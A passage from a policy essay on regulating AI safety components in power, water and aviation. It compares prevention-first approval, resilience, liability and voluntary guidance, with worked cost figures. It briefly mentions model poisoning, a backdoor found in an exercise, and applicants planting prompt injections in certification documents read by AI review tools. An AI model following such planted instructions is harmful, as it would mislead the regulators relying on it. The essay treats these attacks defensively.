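Outside aviation, the EU's AI Act will apply more directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure among high-risk uses. The law names road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers will have to make these components resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through poisoning and adversarial inputs.

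Whether a model counts as a safety component depends on what it does. A model that the town relies on to keep the drinking-water tank from running dry probably would count. A model that only picks the cheapest hours for pumping, while a float switch guarantees the supply, might not.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into products covered by EU safety laws to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

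The Act's high-risk duties apply to most aviation systems only indirectly. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take those duties into account when they write aviation rules, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response. The arrivals tool would therefore face similar requirements under aviation law, starting on a date that depends on when the EU adopts those rules.

Two other EU laws apply whether or not a system contains AI:

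| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large operators, in sectors including energy, water and transport | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents | Countries had to pass national laws by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software, except certified aviation products | Design products securely, supply security updates, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Reporting since September 2026, other duties from December 2027 |

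A water company may be responsible for its network under NIS2, while the maker of its pump controller is responsible for the controller and the AI supplier for the model. A company that builds its own high-risk model also takes on the supplier's duties. A small waterworks often falls outside NIS2, although an attacker could reach it just as easily.

The AI Act's security requirements are general, and a draft standard, prEN 18282, fills in the detail. CEN-CENELEC opened the draft for formal comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in January 2027 (*Artificial intelligence*). The draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from each main type of attack on a model, and how to limit the damage. It also covers red-team tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and criteria for passing.

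Following the standard will be voluntary, but if the Commission formally recognises it, authorities will presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The supplier's system could still be insecure. The draft leaves out conventional network security, lets suppliers justify alternatives when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, and doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks, so a buyer should still ask to see the test results.

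### Outside aviation in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure. The guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology is voluntary, and binding duties depend on the sector. Large electricity companies must follow cybersecurity standards and can be fined for violations. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. The same forecasting model could therefore receive close supervision at a power company but very little at a waterworks.

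The UK relies mainly on existing regulators to supervise AI in their own sectors. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend security duties to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, so if 40 water companies bought their model from one firm, a regulator could supervise that firm directly.

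### Who should check the evidence

The cheapest form of approval is self-declaration, where the supplier checks its own product and signs a statement that it complies. The supplier knows the product best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. The AI Act allows this kind of internal assessment for most AI safety components in power and water.

An accredited third party has less of a conflict of interest, though the supplier usually still pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for audits of leading AI developers that would also suit infrastructure. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

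An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor who visited the arrivals tool's supplier today would therefore have to trust some of the supplier's records, which the disgruntled engineer may have written.

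A regulator with its own testers can demand access and doesn't depend on the supplier for income. But it needs specialists and equipment, and it can come under political pressure to approve a product quickly. Regulators that are short of staff often delegate some of the work to the company they regulate.

The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX examined how delegation can fail. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. In 2019 an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had given the software more authority, but key certification engineers did not know. A congressional inquiry the same year cited an internal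 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees acting for the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

A law passed in December 2020 stops the FAA from delegating some decisions about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. A similar rule should cover an AI's authority. A supplier could check routine items itself, but any increase in what the AI can do should go to the regulator, who should tell everyone whose approval relied on the old limits.

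US politicians are now pressing for faster aircraft certification. In October the transportation secretary called for it, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). A bill in Congress would make the FAA publish a certification plan and expected time ranges for new types of aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*). Publishing timetables needn't weaken the checks, but the bill would also revise the FAA's guidance on delegation, which deserves more scrutiny (summary in congress.wiki, 2026, *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act*).

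An independent assessor whose work the regulator reviews may be enough for the current arrivals tool. The regulator's own testers should test the upgraded version, which could send speeds to aircraft.

### Reporting incidents

Approval depends on what people knew at the time, so regulators need to hear about attacks and failures afterwards. Several EU deadlines may apply to the same event:

| Rule | First deadline | Later reports |
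|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours for an early warning | Fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for an early warning | Fuller notice within 72 hours, then a final report |
| Part-IS | Notice as soon as the organisation knows | Report within 72 hours, then a follow-up |
| AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most other serious incidents | Investigation results |

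A 2022 US law directs CISA to require infrastructure operators to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

Short reporting deadlines are hard to apply to attacks on a model. In the arrivals tool exercise, staff took over an hour to find signs of a backdoor and still couldn't rule out an accident. If operators had to report only confirmed attacks, regulators might never hear of such cases. At the RTCA meeting, one participant suggested that over-reporting is acceptable if organisations can withdraw a report when closer analysis shows the event was minor. This approach would suit AI well, provided regulators don't penalise operators for false alarms.

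Regulators can then order a repair across a whole fleet. In January 2025 Canada's aviation authority ordered action on an unsafe condition in certain Bombardier aircraft. The FAA later contacted owners and operators, and in February 2026 it adopted a rule requiring physical locks on network ports to prevent unauthorised access (National Law Review, *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes*, 2026).

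### Approval after a change

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. An assurance case makes this practical because it links each claim to its evidence. If the supplier retrains the arrivals tool's model, the evidence about the override remains valid, but the supplier has to repeat the tests for ordinary errors. If the airport lowers the minimum gap, much of the evidence about the override also has to be redone.

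The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Learning AI is much harder to approve, because the version in use next month may never have been tested. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. EASA wants developers to decide in advance which data to record, which measures to track and which values should trigger action. For the arrivals tool, one measure could be how often the wind falls outside the range in the training data. EASA also wants safeguards for the integrity of these records, because an attacker could otherwise edit them to hide the tool's declining performance.

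### Regulators' shortage of expertise

A small aviation authority may have nobody who can judge a proof about a neural network or spot a weak red-team test. EASA advises authorities to work out what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and what to send to independent assessors. It also suggests forming a group of specialists in safety, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. Authorities could go further and share specialists, since many will assess the same suppliers.

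AI may do some of the approval work. The FAA is considering it for certification projects, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*. Ryan reported that a finalist in EASA's 2026 AI competition was a tool that helps engineers with certification requirements. Such tools could save specialists hours of searching through documents. But the applicant writes most of those documents and could plant a prompt injection in them, so a person should still read the original evidence for every claim the approval depends on.

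## Deciding whether prevention should come first

Few people are qualified to approve an AI-enabled control system, so governments have to decide when to insist on approval and when to rely on something else. Prevention-first governance requires limits and evidence before deployment and puts the burden of proof on the deployer. Under such rules, an airport may not use the arrivals tool unless it can show that the tool's override works, even if nobody has shown that the override fails.

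The precautionary principle, an older idea from environmental policy, also imposes this burden of proof. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a strong form that requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. A workable prevention-first rule is easier to satisfy, because the approver says in advance what evidence would be enough.

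### The rivals and their supporters

| Approach | Before deployment | After a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention first | The operator limits the AI's authority and proves that the safeguards work | The approver reconsiders the approval |
| Resilience first | The operator shows that it can keep essential service going or restore it quickly | Staff restore service and learn from the attack |
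| Liability after harm | The operator chooses its own safeguards | Victims sue, and a court may order compensation |
| Voluntary guidance | The government gives advice, and the operator decides how much to follow | The government revises its advice |

The European Union leans towards prevention. Sharma and Pursiainen think its AI Act can be read as precautionary, and contrast it with a US national security memorandum that relies mainly on human judgement, supported by central testing. On 16 November 2026, two European Commission advisory groups called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the groups accept that lower-risk uses may move faster, but want stronger testing and oversight for high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses.

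In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) moved away from voluntary guidance after a ransomware attack in May 2021 led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline. The agency first used emergency powers, then proposed permanent cybersecurity rules for pipelines and railways in *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024). The proposal isn't specific to AI. It quotes a 2023 national strategy, which found that voluntary approaches had brought real improvements but inconsistent results, and that the market often puts operators who invest in security at a disadvantage. A pipeline company that spends heavily on security has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and its customers may never notice the difference.

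Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a "resilience shift" in infrastructure policy, from preventing risks to absorbing shocks, recovering and adapting. In November, a US industry coalition asked policymakers to make resilience a priority. Sharma and Pursiainen favour a mixture of prevention and resilience, in which rules limit the AI's autonomy and people handle surprises that its training didn't cover.

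Support for liability comes mainly from law and economics. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) apply it to the developers of the most advanced AI, and criticize many of them for revealing too little about their safety measures and testing. A court would need that information to decide whether a developer had been careless.

Some critics of precaution want more than voluntary guidance. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that rules for specific applications would manage the risks of models like ChatGPT better than one general law. A rule for AI that can stop a town's water pump is a rule of this kind, so someone could accept the institute's argument and still want prevention to come first for that pump.

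### What liability can and can't do

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) provides the standard framework for comparing liability with regulation. It identifies four factors: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Attackers do badly on two of these factors, because a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to appear in a civil court or pay what it orders. In theory, higher damages can make up for the cases in which a culprit escapes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if a culprit has to pay only with probability q, damages should equal the harm divided by q. For a $10 billion loss and a one in 100 chance of having to pay, damages would be $1 trillion, which no attacker could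 pay.

Liability can still influence the operators and suppliers who leave a system open to attack, provided that they have enough to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when they don't. Suppose that a company spends x on care, that p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and that an accident does harm L. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

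x + p(x) × L

But a company whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y. If it cares only about its average costs, it will minimise

x + p(x) × y

and spend too little. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

A small AI supplier could be in the same position. Suppose it has $100 million in assets, power companies across a region use its model, and an attack through the model would cost the public $10 billion. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly probability of that attack from 1% to 0.4% (figures illustrative). The safeguard is worth 0.6% of $10 billion, or $60 million a year, to the public. It is worth only 0.6% of $100 million, or $600,000 a year, to the supplier, so the supplier won't buy it.

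The result also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, the supplier pays whenever its product causes the harm, and the safeguard makes financial sense only if the supplier's assets exceed about $830 million. Under a negligence rule, the supplier pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires this safeguard, buying it removes the whole 1% risk of having to pay, so it makes financial sense once the supplier's assets exceed $500 million. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care from companies that couldn't pay for all the harm, though not from the poorest.

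Under a negligence rule, a court must decide what proper care would have been, which is often unclear for attacks on learned models. Victims must also prove what caused their loss, which may be impossible when a failure caused by poisoning the model looks the same as one caused by an honest mistake.

Insurance would help if companies bought enough of it. Full cover would cost the supplier at least $100 million a year, equal to everything it owns, and 99% of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the public. If the law required the supplier to buy cover, its insurer might charge less for good safeguards, provided it could inspect them. If it couldn't, insurance might make matters worse, because the supplier would no longer bear the cost of its own carelessness.

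Liability does have advantages over regulation. It uses what companies know about their own risks, and it has running costs only when someone is harmed, though Shavell cites estimates that these come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both together is generally better than using either alone. For AI in infrastructure, rules set in advance could establish a minimum for everyone, and the threat of a lawsuit could motivate large companies to do more when they know of a danger the rules missed.

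### Harm that can't wait for a lesson

The simplest reason to put prevention first is that some harms can't be undone. After a blackout, compensation can cover spoiled food but can't revive a patient whose ventilator stopped. Even Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist best known for defending resilience, accepted a version of this argument. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, so people would need to anticipate any difficulties they could not recover from.

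Shared AI models bring infrastructure closer to that situation, because a single flaw can stop every company that uses the same model. Sharma and Pursiainen add that electricity and communications often spread a failure from one kind of infrastructure to another. An individual operator has little reason to spend money on protecting the others, so a common rule can secure protection that operators wouldn't provide if each decided separately.

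Acting early can also be cheaper. Before production, a designer can put an override on separate hardware, or make a controller's signature scheme replaceable, at a modest cost. Afterwards, the operator may have to replace equipment at every site. Regulators also find it harder to reject a system once it is in use. Once airlines have scheduled 40 landings an hour around the arrivals tool, removing it means cancelling flights.

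### Objections to putting prevention first

Delaying approval of an AI tool can also lead to deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool would prevent five deaths a year, that approval takes two years, and that an attack through the tool could kill 200 people. The wait would then lead to ten deaths. The approval process would prevent more deaths than it causes only if it reduced the chance of such an attack over the tool's lifetime by more than five percentage points, which is a lot to expect. But if the tool can prevent most of those deaths by giving staff extra warnings, the regulator can allow that use quickly and reserve the long review for a version that issues commands.

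Sunstein makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind. A hijacked control system makes a vivid news story, so it draws more attention than a crash that a delayed tool would have prevented, which looks like any other crash.

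The objection defeats a rule that counts only the dangers of using AI, but it has less force against one that also counts the dangers of refusing it. Sunstein's later work helps to show where such a rule should be strict. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, this rule gives absurd results, such as banning a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits because the technology might instead lose $10 million. Sunstein also thinks earlier worst-case arguments against nuclear power and genetically modified crops look badly out of date.

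Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people give up by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. If a model could silence the low-level alarm on the drinking-water tank, the worst case would be a town without water, and almost nothing would be lost by forbidding it to do so, so a ban is easy to justify. Forbidding the same model to forecast demand makes little sense, because it would give up real savings to avoid a mistake that staff could correct.

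Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that prevention demands too much foresight, because it works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience relies instead on resources that are useful in almost any emergency, such as money, energy, knowledge and good organisation. Restrictions that slow economic growth can therefore make people less safe. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts some prevention of large-scale harm but usually prefers learning from errors.

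Defenders of infrastructure often know which conditions are dangerous, such as an empty tank or a gap of less than three miles, and how to build a safeguard, such as a float switch or an override. They don't know how likely an attack is. Safeguards that work whatever the cause also need much less foresight than a list of forbidden attacks, because an override responds to the falling water level even if nobody predicted how the attacker would get in.

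Learning from errors also has a weakness here. It works best when errors are small and spread across places and times, but an attacker can wait until the harm would be large, and can strike many places at once. Still, Wildavsky's point about general resources is a good reason not to spend a waterworks' whole security budget on approval and leave nothing for spare pumps and trained staff.

Paperwork can use up that budget. Brundage and colleagues support independent audits of AI developers but warn that audits could turn into "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the technology. Small operators would be hurt most. CSET found large differences in resources within and between infrastructure sectors, and recommended helping poorer operators with money, staff and training data. The Cipher Brief (2024) similarly argues for grants to small freight railways, some of which might struggle to afford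 even the modest requirements TSA proposed.

Regulators can reduce the problem by asking for results, such as a test in which the override keeps aircraft apart, instead of a description of the testing policy. They can also approve a product once for every operator that uses it in the same way. TSA's proposal would cover fewer than 300 operators, including 73 of about 620 freight railways, and would require assessors to have no personal financial interest in the result. These measures don't remove the danger that staff will work towards the inspection, and operators will probably submit weak tests to a regulator that can't recognise them.

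Requiring approval can also keep old software in place, because getting a change approved is too much trouble. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change constantly, so an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. If every change needs full approval, operators would have to either rely on an outdated audit or keep running outdated software. A regulator that hasn't arranged pre-approved change plans or separately approved components should expect prevention-first rules to delay some urgent fixes.

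Some attacks will succeed under any rules. That is a strong argument against spending everything on prevention, especially when only 15% of the practitioners SANS surveyed were confident they could operate safely by hand for more than two days. But a regulator doesn't have to drop prevention to address this, because it can make a practised fallback one of the conditions of approval. Prevention and fallback do compete for money, though, and the value of each depends on the other.

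### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a successful attack on a region's power companies would cost $10 billion, and that prevention-first rules would cut its yearly probability from 1% to 0.4%. The rules are then worth

(0.01 − 0.004) × $10 billion = $60 million a year

In this illustrative example, the rules cost the companies $40 million a year, and the public loses another $30 million a year in benefits from AI that arrives late or never. The total cost of $70 million a year exceeds the benefits of the rules by $10 million.

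Now suppose that attackers are twice as active as the regulator thought, and that the rules still remove 60% of the risk:

| Yearly probability without the rules | With the rules | Value of the rules | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | $30 million | −$40 million |
| 1% | 0.4% | $60 million | −$10 million |
| 2% | 0.8% | $120 million | +$50 million |
| 5% | 2% | $300 million | +$230 million |

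The rules break even if the yearly probability of a successful attack is about 1.2%. Past experience can't show whether the region's probability is above or below that. Twenty years without a successful attack would have an 82% chance of happening if the true probability were 1% a year, and a 67% chance if it were 2%, so such a record would barely help distinguish the two. It would also be out of date if attackers had since acquired better AI.

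Sunstein shows that a regulator can sometimes decide without knowing the probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost. This method fails for the power companies if the probability could be either 1% or 2%, because the value could then be either $60 million or $120 million, and the cost is between the two.

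However, adopting the rules when the probability is 1% wastes $10 million a year, while rejecting them when it is 2% wastes $50 million. On average, the rules are worthwhile if there is more than a one in six chance that the higher figure is right. A regulator only has to decide whether the chance is greater than that, which is a much easier question to put to people who study attackers. It doesn't need to assume that the two figures are equally likely, an assumption Sunstein would object to because nothing supports it.

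Attackers can also change the answer by adapting. If they find other routes and the rules remove only 30% of the risk instead of 60%, the rules are worth $60 million even at a probability of 2%, which is less than they cost. Better recovery plans also reduce the value of the rules. If these plans halved the loss to $5 billion, rules that remove 60% of the risk would be worth only $30 million at a probability of 1%. The rules also reduce the value of recovery plans, since halving the loss saves $50 million a year without the rules and $20 million with them. The calculation leaves out the benefits of recovery plans after storms and faulty updates.

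A regulator may achieve more by designing the rules well than by refining its estimate of the threat. Suppose rules covering only the commands that could cause the $10 billion loss would remove the same 60% of the risk, at a cost of $20 million plus $10 million in lost benefits. These rules would be worth having if the yearly probability of the loss were above 0.5%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of TSA's proposal, which the agency expects to cost about $308 million a year. If the typical loss were $10 billion, the rules would have to prevent about one such attack every 32 years to cover their cost. The true losses could be much smaller or larger, and the rules would also prevent lesser attacks, so this estimate can't settle whether the proposal is worthwhile.

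### Aviation as a precedent

Supporters of prior approval often point to airlines, because manufacturers need approval before selling an aircraft and airlines need it before flying one. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of being killed on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, a factor of about 39.

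Prior approval didn't achieve this alone. Engines and navigation improved, and after investigators studied an accident in detail, regulators could order repairs to every aircraft of the same type. The approval process missed the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, and Boeing changed the design only after two crashes. Aviation's record therefore supports both Wildavsky and his critics, because much of the industry's knowledge came from errors, and regulators used the approval system to turn that knowledge into requirements for new designs.

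This method suits accidents better than attacks. A repair that stops cracks in a wing will keep working after investigators publish their report, but an attacker can read a report and try something else. Investigators of attacks may also have to keep details secret, which makes it harder for other operators to learn from the attacks. CSET found in 2024 that cybersecurity had well-established channels for sharing information but AI had no equivalent. It suggested using those channels for AI security and considering a central body to analyse AI problems across sectors.

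Aviation's experience with deliberate attackers is more mixed. Hijackers seized more than 20 US aircraft a year around 1970. The number fell to a handful after the United States began screening all passengers in 1973, although an agreement with Cuba to punish or return hijackers also helped. Screening worked as prevention against people trying to defeat it, but it didn't stop the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the hijackers used small blades and exploited crews' training to cooperate.

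Regulators then required stronger cockpit doors. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as designed, but its designers had planned for an attacker outside the cockpit. Before adding a lock to an AI system's controls, an approver should ask what an insider could do with it.

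Infrastructure also differs from aviation in scale. A few manufacturers build most airliners, so regulators can examine each design closely. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a few employees, and no regulator could give each one the same attention. Aviation regulation is a better model for approving a widely used AI product than for approving every water system that installs it.

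### When each approach is stronger

| Approach | Stronger when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention first | Harm is severe and permanent, one flaw could affect many sites, and testers can check the safeguards | The AI has little authority, its benefits are large, or nobody knows what evidence to ask for |
| Resilience first | Staff can restore service before anyone gets hurt, and the threats are too varied to foresee | Harm follows within minutes, or recovery depends on equipment that the attack has also disabled |
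| Liability after harm | Victims can prove who was careless, and that company can pay | The culprit is abroad, the cause is uncertain, or the loss exceeds the company's assets |
| Voluntary guidance | Operators have skilled staff and would bear most of the loss themselves | Operators lack money, or competitors gain by spending less on security |

A single site may need several of these approaches. For the model that forecasts demand at the drinking-water tank, voluntary guidance and a working float switch may be enough, because staff have hours to correct a mistake. If the model's supplier serves 40 water companies, it becomes worthwhile to require approval of the supplier's update process and to require each company to show that it can pump without the model.

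The case for prevention-first rules is stronger for the arrivals tool's proposed upgrade than for either of the others. If the tool sends an aircraft a bad speed, there are about two minutes to act. Nobody can reverse a collision, and the supplier could not pay for collisions at every airport that uses its software. The regulator should therefore require proof before the tool can send speeds to aircraft. It should also require the airport to keep practising at 34 landings an hour without the tool, because the proof might be wrong.
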